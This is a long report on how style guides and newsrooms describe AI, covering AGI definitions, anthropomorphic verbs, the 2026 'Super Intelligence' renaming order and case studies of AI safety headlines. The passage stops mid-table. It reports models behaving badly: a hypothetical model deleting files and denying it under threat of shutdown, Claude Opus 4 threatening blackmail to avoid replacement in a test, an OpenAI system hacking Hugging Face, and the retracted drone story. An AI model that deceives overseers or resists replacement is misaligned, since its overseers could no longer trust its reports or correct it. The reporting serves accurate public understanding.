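Axios' *All the AI terms you need to know* (2023) is a glossary for the news outlet's readers. The Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading (CIEP), a British body whose members edit books and reports more often than breaking news, published its *AI Glossary* in 2025. Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit news and opinion site, has no comparable glossary, but its editor, Justin Hendrix, said on its podcast that the site had "more or less tried" to follow principles by Emily Tucker of Georgetown Law.

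| Guide | What AGI is | Advice on human-like wording |
|---|---|---|
| AP | An "emerging branch" of AI | Don't attribute human characteristics to AI or use gendered pronouns for it |
| Axios | A "still-unachieved goal" | Puts "know" in quotation marks when the subject is a machine |
| CIEP | A "hypothetical" system that can do all kinds of human tasks, including physical and emotional ones | "AI system" helps to avoid the suggestion of a person |
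| Tech Policy Press | Not among the principles | Attribute agency to the people who build and use a technology, never to the technology |

People who write such advice find it hard to follow. Axios is careful about "know", but later in the same sentence describes systems that "make sense of the information". CIEP describes agents that "decide on" a series of steps and chatbots that "remember" a limited number of words. In the Reuters Institute's *Focus on the humans, not the robots* (2023), Burke called human-like descriptions the most obvious fault in recent coverage, then in her next answer asked what a model "knows as its basis for language". These phrases are unlikely to mislead anyone, but they suggest that ordinary English has few convenient verbs for what this software does.

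The AP's ten entries and the CIEP glossary also leave out "AI safety" and "doomer", which cause as much confusion as AGI. Jarvis (2026), in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, complains that a Politico headline after the November 2026 midterm elections used "AI doomers" for the voters and campaigners who had united against AI companies. Politico itself described this coalition as "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates". Jarvis wants to keep "doomer" for technologists who warn that their own products could doom humanity and ask to be in charge of them anyway. That leaves no name for people who fear extinction and have no company to promote. But the complaint about "safety" is fair. To a child-safety advocate the word might mean keeping a chatbot from harming a teenager, while to a laboratory it might mean keeping control of a future model, and a reporter who quotes both needs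 to explain which meaning each intends.

### Is AGI a branch or a goal?

The AP's definition of AGI as a "branch" of AI makes it a field of study, as oncology is a branch of medicine. The researchers who organised the first AGI conference in 2008 did use the term for a research programme, but in the news it nearly always means the machine. If the AP's definition replaced the abbreviation, one headline about Astra would read "Greg Brockman says an emerging branch of artificial intelligence has arrived", which is not what anyone understood him to mean. The AP's own entry uses both meanings, because its advice about "evaluating claims of artificial general intelligence" only makes sense if the term means a machine. The AP's 2024 explainer by O'Brien used the machine sense throughout its definition.

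"Goal" is closer to how companies use the term. Axios's "still-unachieved" was a safe description in November 2023 but is now disputed. CIEP's "hypothetical" has the same problem, and its requirement for physical and emotional tasks would rule out almost anything a software company could announce. A reporter could avoid both problems by describing AGI as AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, a level that several companies are aiming for and some executives claim AI has reached.

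### Eighteen pitfalls

The best-known advice from outside the news business, Kapoor and Narayanan's *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (2022), predates ChatGPT. It draws on more than 50 stories from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. Some of the pitfalls are false comparisons between people and machines, such as a picture of a humanoid robot above a story about software that analyses financial data. Others are exaggerations, including claims that go beyond the study a reporter cites. Two concern sources: treating a company's staff as neutral experts, and copying phrases from its publicity. In the rest, a reporter hides a system's limits by leaving them out, putting them in the last paragraph, or attributing them to "skeptics" who supposedly fail to see the technology's promise.

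*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* takes many of its examples from a December 2019 New York Times feature, in which it counts 19 problems. The feature reported that Bakpax, a product for marking homework, "teaches itself how to score", but the software compared pupils' answers with correct answers that someone had entered. The feature also cited research on machine learning in schools, but the study it linked to did not mention machine learning. The post notes that Bakpax closed in May 2022. In another case, CNN reported that AI might diagnose disease as well as specialists do. An expert quoted at the end of the story said the real news was that "the general standard of evaluating performance of AI is shoddy".

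Kapoor and Narayanan showed that well-known outlets made these mistakes, but not how common the mistakes were in AI coverage as a whole. A slide in CASW's *Researcher encourages journalists to understand varied risks posed by uses of AI* lists attributing agency to AI among the most frequent mistakes in their sample. Their checklist has long been used in training, and *Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, a UNESCO handbook, reprints it in full.

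Two of Kapoor and Narayanan's pitfalls now need revision. In the first, they warn against describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, "or implying that they may soon be able to do so". The AP's 2026 entry on AI agents rightly describes agents this way, because companies now sell systems that work for hours with nobody watching each step. In the second, Kapoor and Narayanan object to comparing AI with human skill because AI tools "only work in a narrow range of settings". That description fits homework-marking tools better than current models.

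Their advice on numbers and sources is still useful. They warn against printing a figure such as "90% accuracy" without saying how it was measured. This applies to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which depended so heavily on the testing software that a story with only the higher or only the lower score would mislead readers. Kapoor later wrote another guide with the journalists Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen, for which they interviewed the researcher Abeba Birhane. Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI* reports that Birhane told them reporters who just repeat what a model's producer says "end up becoming a PR machine themselves".

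### Whether AI systems think

On September 23, 2026, the AP Stylebook reminded writers on X that artificial intelligence systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and advised them to avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected the angry replies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described Optimus Prime, a fictional robot, as mourning and loving, and argued that people often use such words "without literal commitment". Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that AIs "clearly think and understand", arguing that a definition of thinking must be bad if it excludes a system able to solve famous mathematical problems.

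All three critics work for companies that sell AI, so the AP's own advice about motives applies to them. Their arguments are quite different. Ball makes a claim about AI that is as confident as the AP's, while Rozenshtein objects only to the AP's confidence. His objection would be just as good from someone with no stake.

The four verbs in the post raise different questions too. Whether a system feels anything is a question about consciousness, and no existing test can answer it. Whether it understands a contract depends partly on what "understand" means. In one ordinary sense of the word, a reporter could check by asking the system hard questions about the contract. "Want" matters most to AI safety. Bostrom argues that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no feelings. Readers told by the AP that AI wants nothing may wrongly conclude that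 it can't pursue a goal against its makers' wishes.

The phrase "not conscious" in the AP's main entry on AI is a disputed claim, though most readers would probably accept it. Even Landymore, who sides with the AP, concedes that philosophers and scientists debate the matter to some extent. The AP could justify its rule without this claim by telling reporters not to state in their own words that a system has feelings, because evidence is lacking. Reporters already write "the accused man" before a trial because nobody has yet proved his guilt, and they don't assert his innocence by doing so.

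The post appeared during a longer argument. In late August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had published a plain-English account of the Hugging Face break-in that described groups of AI agents as "civilizations" that "felt" time pass. Hurley (2026) followed the reaction in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called the account "dangerously misleading". Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Google DeepMind asked safety researchers to stop using words such as "suicide" for an agent's shutdown. Critics of this language thought that it went beyond the evidence, took the blame off companies, or prepared the public to grant machines unwarranted moral standing. Shevlin replied that there were "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism", because people who think of these systems as tools will expect them to be more passive and less capable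 than they are. Hurley found that a person's employer was a poor guide to which side they took; Shevlin and Kasirzadeh both work for Google DeepMind.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), an advice column by Anika Collier Navaroli, defends the AP. Navaroli compares the agents at OpenAI to a young relative who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password from a previous holiday. Nobody would say that the child, who had "good pattern-recognition skills and a ton of motivation", had "escaped containment". The comparison is an effective joke about overheated language but a poor argument for the AP's rule, since motivation is one of the things the AP says AI systems lack. Navaroli is more persuasive on accountability, arguing that companies chose how to build and test these systems and that "going rogue" makes the result sound like the machine's own doing.

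Davis (2026) argued in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, published in November in the news industry trade magazine Editor and Publisher, that journalists may unintentionally mislead audiences when they describe AI's behaviour in human terms. Davis said that attributing intentions, motives and emotions to machines can make them seem more threatening than they are. In an October column, *Beyond the AI monolith*, Davis (2026) objected to the single word "AI" because it hides important differences between technologies.

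Davis and Shevlin therefore make opposite predictions about readers. One is that human language makes them too afraid, and the other is that avoiding it makes them too relaxed. Both could be right about different words. "Plotted" is alarming, but in PR Daily's *Grammar Girl lays out new AP style rules*, the grammar writer Mignon Fogarty gives the reassuring example of a chatbot that is "excited to help you". Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* notes that human-like voices and personas can increase trust in a product. At least one experiment has directly tested how anthropomorphic wording affects readers.

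The AP tolerates "hallucinate" despite its rule. Reporters who use the word must explain that the technology produces falsehoods, and the AP notes that some people in the field prefer "confabulation" or simpler terms. In August 2026, someone on Bluesky asked the AP to ban the word as "inaccurate" and "industry-friendly". According to PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026), the AP seemed open to discussing its position but unlikely to change it yet. "Made up" would be shorter and clearer, but it also makes the software sound like a person.

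### How to report a deception

The rule is hardest to follow in stories about tests of AI models. EPIC's *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, a post by a privacy group, objects to headlines such as "Anthropic's New AI Model Shows Ability to Deceive and Blackmail" because they suggest that AI tools behave intentionally. But the finding of deception made the test newsworthy, and "deceive" ordinarily implies an intention to mislead.

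Suppose a company asks a new model to tidy a folder without deleting anything, and warns it that a serious mistake will lead to a shutdown. In 12 of 100 runs, the model deletes a file and then tells the testers it deleted nothing, although the computer's log records the deletion. When the testers remove the warning and repeat the 100 runs, the model still deletes files but reports every deletion. A reporter might describe these results in several ways.

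| Sentence | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| "The model lied to its testers because it feared a shutdown." | It is short, and readers see that the falsehood had a use | Nobody measured fear, and it sounds as if the model always lies |
| "Software from the company produced inaccurate statements during testing." | It makes no claim about a mind, and it mentions the company | It would also describe a chatbot that got a date wrong |
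| "In 12 of 100 tests, the company's model deleted a file and told testers it hadn't. It did so only when its instructions mentioned a shutdown." | Readers get the evidence and can judge it | It is more than twice as long as the first sentence, and "told" is still a human verb |

The second sentence follows the AP's rule most strictly but is the least accurate of the three, because it doesn't distinguish an error from a deception. Errors are just as likely when nothing depends on the answer, but here the false statements appeared only when telling the truth had a downside. A reporter can describe that pattern without deciding whether the model has a mind, and "deceived" is then a reasonable short word for it. Biologists say that some orchids deceive wasps, and readers understand that the flowers have no intentions. Readers are much more likely to take the word literally when the subject is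 a chatbot, though, because chatbots answer questions in fluent English.

Tech Policy Press tries to follow the principle that only people can have agency, but a reporter applying it would have to write that the company deceived its own testers. That is false, because nobody there told the model to hide anything. Matthew Kenney, a critic of anthropomorphic language whom Hurley quotes, described the Hugging Face incident better: "OpenAI built a system that hacked HF". His wording makes OpenAI responsible for building the system and still attributes the hacking to the system.

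*How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) suggests describing what people built a system to do and attributing agency to the people who use it. Bender and Inie admit that the resulting wording can be longer and clunky, but think this isn't necessarily bad if it makes people stop and think. Their earlier op-ed in Tech Policy Press, *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, says that the difficulty doesn't excuse journalists from finding clear wording. Their method works well for a product that does what its makers intended, but it is less useful when a system does something nobody built it to do, which is what most AI safety stories are about.

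A workable compromise for a reporter on deadline is to freely use verbs for what the system did (deleted, sent, copied), since a log can confirm them. Verbs like "planned" need evidence, such as written reasoning that sets out the steps in advance, and the story should mention that evidence. Verbs of feeling can stay inside quotation marks.

### Far-off futures

The AP warned against "focusing entirely on far-off futures" in August 2023, three months after the 22-word statement on extinction. Hendrix noted in his interview with Burke that the new chapter describes stories about AI wiping out humanity as decades old. Burke answered that reporters should step outside those stories and cover AI like any other beat. Kapoor and Narayanan gave a reason for this in their 2022 post *Eighteen pitfalls*, which says that talk of extinction overshadows present problems such as bias and tools that don't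 work. Stories about extinction compete for limited front-page space with stories about people being harmed now, such as job applicants screened by a biased system.

The word "entirely" in the AP's advice leaves room for stories about the future as long as they aren't the only ones. The harder question in late 2026 is what counts as far off. When the AP gave the advice, it could treat AGI as distant without much argument. Since then, OpenAI's president has announced an "AGI era", and the company's leaders have proposed limits on how smart superintelligence gets. Editors who cut such material as speculation would leave out what some of the world's richest companies are trying to do, but accepting those companies' timetable would break another AP rule, against repeating companies' claims about their power without checking them. Some critics of the coverage want newsrooms to treat AGI as a serious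 news subject for similar reasons.

Reporters can ask most of the AP's questions about a plan as well as a product. A company that intends to build a superintelligence has already hired people, signed contracts for data centres and decided which safeguards to pay for, and a reporter can check these now. Reporters can also ask who at OpenAI can stop a training run, or who outside the company would find out if it ignored the limits it proposed, without knowing when AGI will arrive.

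## The 2026 order to call AI "Super Intelligence" and how newsrooms responded

Style guides mostly help reporters avoid adopting companies' vocabulary. In the autumn of 2026, the pressure to change terms came from the US government, when President Donald Trump decided that AI as a whole needed a new name.

Trump began by running several polls on Truth Social, his social network, about a replacement for the term "artificial intelligence," which he called inaccurate on September 19. One proposed name angered some of his religious supporters, and he tried to fix the poll the next day, according to Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026). *Trump Declares War on Two Words in Bizarre Spat With Murdoch Paper* (Rosciglione, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" by about 30 percent. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*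 (Walker, 2026) reports that "superior intelligence" won at least one poll, and both reports could be right because there were several polls.

On September 22 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", and that US documents would now call it "super intelligence". He hoped other countries would do the same in their documents. In the same speech, as Walker quotes it, he also used the old name, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control "artificial intelligence" and mocking people who say that "AI is going to kill us all".

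Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary at the State Department, acted on the speech the same day. He emailed the staff of the bureau that runs US missions to the UN and similar bodies, telling them to change every reference and to use "SI" in all remarks. The AP obtained the email, and its story ran on ABC News as *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026). The AP could not establish whether any other bureau had received such an instruction. This limit appears in the story's first sentence but not in its headline or in the summary above Euronews' *'Artificial' is out* (2026), which says the department is "telling its diplomats" to say SI.

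Trump signed the formal order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on September 29, around the time of a White House lunch with the heads of technology companies. He told reporters that "the biggest, the smartest, the greatest people" in the field had changed the name. Rosciglione reports that the executives used the word "superintelligence" with reporters right afterwards. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), WIRED sharply criticized them, reporting that billionaires who had talked obsessively about AI for years went along meekly and that their silence let Trump claim their blessing. Some of these companies already used "superintelligence" for what they hoped to build, so a reporter who quoted an executive that afternoon could not tell from the word alone which meaning the executive intended.

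### What the order covers

Executive departments and agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a clause in which Trump declared that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". It isn't clear how this requires a press officer to handle a question about AI. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, offered one interpretation in November when he told a reporter, "We call it SI around here, remember?"

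The order binds only the executive branch, so businesses, researchers and journalists don't have to change what they write. Agencies must follow it only as far as existing law allows. Laws, regulations, contracts and grants that already use the term "artificial intelligence" will keep it until someone amends them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Silverman (2026) writes in Newsweek's *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"* that the Supreme Court gives a government wide freedom to choose its own words when it speaks for itself, but a president can't override an act of Congress because he prefers different terminology.

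For a reporter, the most important part of Trump's order is its definition of Super Intelligence, which covers everything that the term "artificial intelligence" already covers in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. That section, part of a law on AI research, describes a machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people and make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It sets no minimum level of ability, so the order's term includes frontier chatbots and also software that suggests the next film to watch, which is not a superintelligence in the older, technical sense.

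The reasons in the order are narrower than this definition. They concern "today's frontier systems", which Trump says do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". This supports renaming the most capable systems, but the order renames all AI systems, including the many ordinary programs that automate one discrete task.

The borrowed definition is meant to be temporary. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new one for Congress to enact. Free Press Journal reports that the draft will go to Congress, while *The government stops saying AI* (2026), from Inside the Suits, a small site that tracks the order, says it will go to the president. Newsweek was still using the borrowed definition on December 6. If Congress restricted the term to systems of very high ability, federal usage would move closer to the technical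 meaning, and agencies would have to return to the old name for most of what they now call SI.

### One name for two things

In a *60 Minutes* interview that CBS aired on November 8, Trump said that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was "all in to SI, as I call it". If an editor had turned this into the headline "Xi 'all in' on super intelligence, Trump says", the order's definition would have made it mean only that China was enthusiastic about AI, which was already well known. Under the technical definition, it would have meant that China had committed itself to building a machine that can outthink all of humanity, which would have been one of the most important stories of the year.

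The phrase "as I call it" suggests the first meaning, but headline writers tend to cut such phrases. Even the full exchange isn't entirely clear, because Trump then said "it really is super intelligence", which sounds like a claim about what the technology can do. A careful reporter would need to add a clause such as "using his administration's name for all artificial intelligence".

The opposite confusion is also possible. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Someone who had learned the word from federal websites might think he was proposing to outlaw every chatbot and recommendation system in the country.

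The renaming has also made old documents harder to use. Inside the Suits noticed that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued with the order, applies the new name retroactively. It mentions a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the renaming, and attributes "SI policies" to the previous administration, though it leaves the title of "America's AI Action Plan" unchanged. The Department of Energy's *Super Intelligence* (2024) is a topic page first published in November 2024. Staff last changed it on October 8, 2026, and the file name of its banner image still contains the words "Artificial Intelligence". Citing the page by its title and original date would wrongly suggest that Joe Biden's Energy Department was promoting Super Intelligence two months before he left office.

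### The reasons for the name and the objections

Trump's main complaint is that "artificial" suggests a fake. The word can mean that, as in artificial flowers, but it can also mean "made by people", as in artificial light. The scientists who adopted the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s used it in the second sense, for something they proposed to build. Nvidia's Jensen Huang sided with Trump, saying the term was like calling a car a "fake horse".

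Trump's second reason, given in the order itself, was the "limitless opportunities" that the technology creates for Americans. White House spokesperson Liz Huston repeated it in October, telling Newsweek that the government should use a name reflecting the "full promise and opportunities of this technology" and that the new name reinforced the administration's focus on innovation and the economy. This is an unusually open example of framing, because Huston defended the name as a way to make people think about benefits, without claiming that it would help anyone tell one system from another.

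Reporters described the same motive less favourably. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's opening line, which describes the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Walker connects the order to protests over data centres and worries about jobs, at a time when Trump's advisers were warning him that distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. These accounts are compatible with what Huston said, because a government that wants people to notice a technology's promise will usually also want them to pay less attention to its risks.

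The most important objection for AI safety is that the term already had another meaning. Campaigners had asked governments to prohibit superintelligence a year earlier, and many safety researchers fear losing control of it. Trump told the UN that "we will only encourage super intelligence", which in the technical sense is a promise to speed up what the campaigners want stopped. Walker pointed out the older meaning on the day of the speech and asked the White House whether Trump had intended it, but got no immediate reply. When one word covers both the hazard and the whole industry, anyone who calls for a ban on the hazard has to explain that they don't mean the industry.

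The new name might not reassure people. "Super" implies a more powerful machine than "artificial" does, and a nervous reader could find it more alarming. Trump seemed to notice this on December 4, when he said the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

Wiley's lawyers warn of practical complications if federal terminology diverges from that of state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules, which all use the term "AI".

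### Quotation marks, capitals and spaces

The AP does not appear to have ruled publicly on the new name, so its practice is the best guide to its policy. Its story on the State Department email put "super intelligence" in lower case and inside quotation marks, and used "AI" in its own wording. Axios and Politico did the same in their first reports, as did The Next Web in its story on the signing, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

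Quotation marks show that someone else chose the term, but they don't explain what it means. A reader who already knew the technical sense could conclude from any of these headlines that Trump believes today's AI has surpassed humanity. Axios was the most helpful of the four, because Walker explained that "superintelligence" already had another meaning.

Capitals could distinguish the government's term from the technical one, and Fox Business used them. The headline of Compton (2026), *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, puts the full name in capitals and quotation marks, but later mentions a "separate SI accord" without quotation marks around "SI". The accord was an agreement that technology companies made at the White House. Trump later called it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", so the abbreviation may simply have followed its name, but "SI"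 still reads as an ordinary word in the headline.

RedState, a sympathetic conservative site, went furthest towards adopting the term. In its summary, *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (Clark, 2026) describes Trump as opening "a new era of Super Intelligence", with no quotation marks around the term, as if this were plain fact. Yet the same sentence returns to the familiar abbreviation when it praises "AI leadership in the US".

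The capitals in "Super Intelligence" disappear in speech and carry no information in a headline that capitalises every main word. The space between the two words is lost even more easily. *AI by any other name?*, Dickey's analysis for a privacy professionals' association, has two words in its headline and one in its summary. Some translators can't keep the space at all. Euronews published its story in more than a dozen languages, and the web addresses of the German, Spanish and Polish versions all use a single word (*Superintelligenz* in German). In those languages that is also the ordinary word for a mind beyond human ability, so Trump's term and Bostrom's become identical.

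Newsweek was less careful with the two terms in December than in October. In October, Silverman put "Super Intelligence" in quotation marks and explained how it differed from the older "superintelligence". In December, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, used the technical spelling in the headline and wrote that the order told agencies to say "SI or superintelligence". Giella explains further down that the industry writes one word and Trump writes two. But the article also answers the question "What Is Superintelligence?" with the technical meaning. It includes a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that people could not keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than they are, though he was not talking about everything in section 9401(3).

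Throughout CBS's *60 Minutes* interview, the interviewer said "AI" and Trump said "SI", and the network kept both terms in its transcript. Viewers could work out that both were discussing the same thing.

### "The enemy"

On October 8, Trump went beyond federal agencies and wrote on Truth Social that the White House considered anyone who used the term "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" He named no penalty. The Stochastic Parrot's *An Enemy Declared, and Nobody Says What Happens to One* (2026) compared how 16 outlets covered the post and found that they disagreed about whether it could have any effect. The site is run by software, so its sorting of the coverage deserves some caution.

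On October 27 he asked when the Wall Street Journal would start using SI, a name he said "virtually everyone else is using, or soon will be". He promised that "in short order" the government would ban the old term "in all relevant documents, and everything else, due to its inaccuracy".

Reporters interpreted the words "everything else" differently. The Stochastic Parrot looked at 11 outlets in *Trump Said He'd Ban the Term 'AI.'* (2026) and found that nine quoted the same sentence but drew different conclusions about its reach. Some described a ban on everyone, some a ban within the executive branch, and some only an intention to do something unspecified. Silverman's article opens by saying that Trump "is officially banning" the terms, although the post it quotes was about the future. It later says that the order doesn't stop journalists from writing "AI". Inside the Suits was more exact.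 The September order had already required agencies to drop the old term, so the post promised a further step without naming any document that would carry it out.

When Shannon Bream, an anchor at the Trump-friendly Fox News, repeatedly said "artificial intelligence" during a broadcast, Trump corrected her on Truth Social, according to EconoTimes' *Republican Politicians Mostly Keep Using “AI” Despite Trump’s Push* (2026). He added that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the new term mandatory. Brit Hume, Fox's chief political analyst, replied that Americans could use whichever term they liked and that no government agency could impose one on private speakers.

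Trump did not say who the SEC would require to use the term. The commission has no authority over newsroom style, but it regulates what public companies disclose to investors. If it required "Super Intelligence" in company filings, business reporters, who quote those filings every day, would have to repeat the term or replace it with "AI".

### The Gulf of Mexico precedent

Newsrooms had been through a similar dispute after Trump ordered the federal government in January 2025 to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". The AP decided to keep the old name and mention the new one. It reasoned that other countries border the gulf and don't have to recognise the order, and that a global news agency needs place names its readers will know. It accepted Trump's renaming of Denali as Mount McKinley because the mountain is entirely within the United States and a president has authority over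 its federal name.

In February 2025 the White House began to exclude AP reporters from the Oval Office, Air Force One and other places where a small group of journalists follows the president. The AP sued. In April Trevor McFadden, a Trump-appointed district judge, ruled that if officials let some journalists into such events, they could not shut out others because of their viewpoint. In June an appeals court panel voted two to one to suspend most of that ruling. The majority thought the president could probably choose whom to admit to small, restricted spaces such as the Oval Office, even based on their viewpoint. The panel left McFadden's ruling in force for larger events in the East Room. The full court declined to step in that July, and the appeal was still undecided at the end of 2025.

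The AP's reasoning about the gulf also applies to AI, because the technology doesn't belong to one country and readers everywhere know it by its old name. By that reasoning, a news agency would keep "artificial intelligence" and mention the president's term where it is relevant, as the AP did in its September story.

Newsrooms have a stronger case for keeping "AI" than they had for keeping "Gulf of Mexico." "Gulf of America" annoyed many people, but it referred to the same water, and nobody had been using the phrase for a different sea. A newspaper that adopted it would have offended some readers without misinforming them about where a hurricane was heading. A newspaper that adopted "Super Intelligence" would be using a term that already had another meaning, and much of the news on the subject is about the difference between AI and superintelligence.

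The lawsuit also shows the limits of Hume's answer to Trump. Hume was right that no agency can dictate a broadcaster's vocabulary, but under the June 2025 decision, the White House could keep a news organisation out of the Oval Office because it disliked the organisation's wording. Losing that access harms an outlet that depends on it, even though nobody has forced the outlet to write anything.

### Who uses the new name

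Federal websites changed slowly at first, then thoroughly. The order set no deadline for the switch, so agencies could still write "AI" in October without breaking it. Inside the Suits checked several pages on October 2 and again on October 29. Between those dates, the AI.gov site changed its title to "SI.gov" and removed every mention of AI, and the slogan on the White House menu became "Lead the World in SI". One link labelled "AI.Gov" remained. The government also renamed its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose name now ends in "Standards for Super Intelligence".

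The name has caught on much less outside the agencies. The Washington Post examined a recent sample of social media posts by Republican politicians and found that only one in 12 used "super intelligence", EconoTimes reported on December 3.

| Speaker or site | Does the order apply? | New name | Old name |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI.gov on October 2 | Yes | None | 45 uses |
| The same site on October 29 | Yes | In the title | None |
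| Kevin Warsh, chairman of the Federal Reserve, on several panels | Unclear, since the Fed is independent | About 25 uses | Not reported |
| The other speakers on those panels | Not reported | Not reported | 141 uses |
| Jensen Huang at congressional committees on December 1 | No | None | 17 uses |

These samples are small, and EconoTimes doesn't give the number of posts or the dates they covered, but the pattern is clear. Most people who must use the name do, while most who have a choice don't, including members of Trump's party. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, kept saying "AI" on his podcast. Huang's count is the strongest evidence, because he had argued publicly that the old name was bad.

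A few business leaders did adopt the new term. Elon Musk announced that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, and wrote on X about "Super Intelligence (fka AI)", meaning "formerly known as AI".

The day after Trump signed his order, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued one under which state agencies will keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ...". Many of the largest AI companies are based in California, so a reporter covering one of them may now have a federal document about SI and a state document about AI, and have to tell readers that both concern the same product.

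Giella found that by December federal officials were mostly complying, but often used "Super Intelligence" and "AI" side by side. On its page about Pax Silica, a programme to secure the AI supply chain, the State Department calls the programme its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced research awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names.

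Congress may not adopt the term either. On December 1, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that Congress would not call artificial intelligence SI from 2027. He made an exception for any leading language model that has cleared, or nearly cleared, what he called "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu used the term in its older, technical sense but spelled it as two words.

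## Case studies of AI safety stories and their headlines

A misleading story about AI safety is often based on a more careful document, and comparing the two shows where the meaning changed. The best-known cases can show how particular mistakes happen, but not how often reporters make them or whether readers believed the headlines. These cases are a poor sample of the coverage as a whole because people remember stories that caused arguments, and accurate reports of routine tests rarely do.

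### Three earlier stories

In June 2022 the Washington Post published *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. The engineer, Blake Lemoine, had been testing a chatbot called LaMDA, and his evidence was a conversation in which it called itself a person and described its feelings. The transcript he released combined several chats, and he and a collaborator had edited some of their own questions, as they admitted in a note. One question assumed that LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. A chatbot that has learned from human writing will easily go along with a question like that, so the conversation was very weak evidence. The Post's headline and the Guardian's, *Google engineer put on leave after saying AI chatbot has become sentient*, both attributed the belief to Lemoine. Neither is false, but a headline has no room to explain why his evidence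 was weak.

A year later, Vice repeated an error from a source that appeared authoritative. The Royal Aeronautical Society had published a summary of a London defence conference at which Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator for holding it back. Vice reported the summary faithfully and kept the word "simulated" in its headline, *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*. The Air Force then denied running any such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

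The third story began in November 2023, during the week when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back. Reuters published *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster, sources say*, about a letter describing a discovery that the researchers thought could threaten humanity. Reuters said it had not seen the letter. Its sources connected the warning to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could solve math problems at the level of a schoolchild. The Verge soon cited a person who said the board had never received such a letter, which made the whole story easy to dismiss. But the research was real and important. In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry. OpenAI released the result that September as o1, its first "reasoning" model.

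### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a long report on the company's tests of the model. In one group of tests, Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it emails to read. The emails implied that another AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The instructions told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, doing so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values, and more often when the values differed.

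Anthropic said in the same passage that it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred to send pleas to the people making the decision.

Most headlines did not mention that the behaviour occurred in a test. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* makes the behaviour sound habitual. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* presents it as a past event with a victim, although the engineer did not exist. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* implies that the invented engineer worked at Anthropic. Entrepreneur's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025) presents the result as a prediction about the reader.

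The articles were better than their headlines. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opens by saying the model "isn't afraid" to use blackmail, then describes nearly the full set-up. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) describes much less of it.

| Detail in the system card | BBC | Fox Business | Shibu | Axios |
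|---|---|---|---|---|
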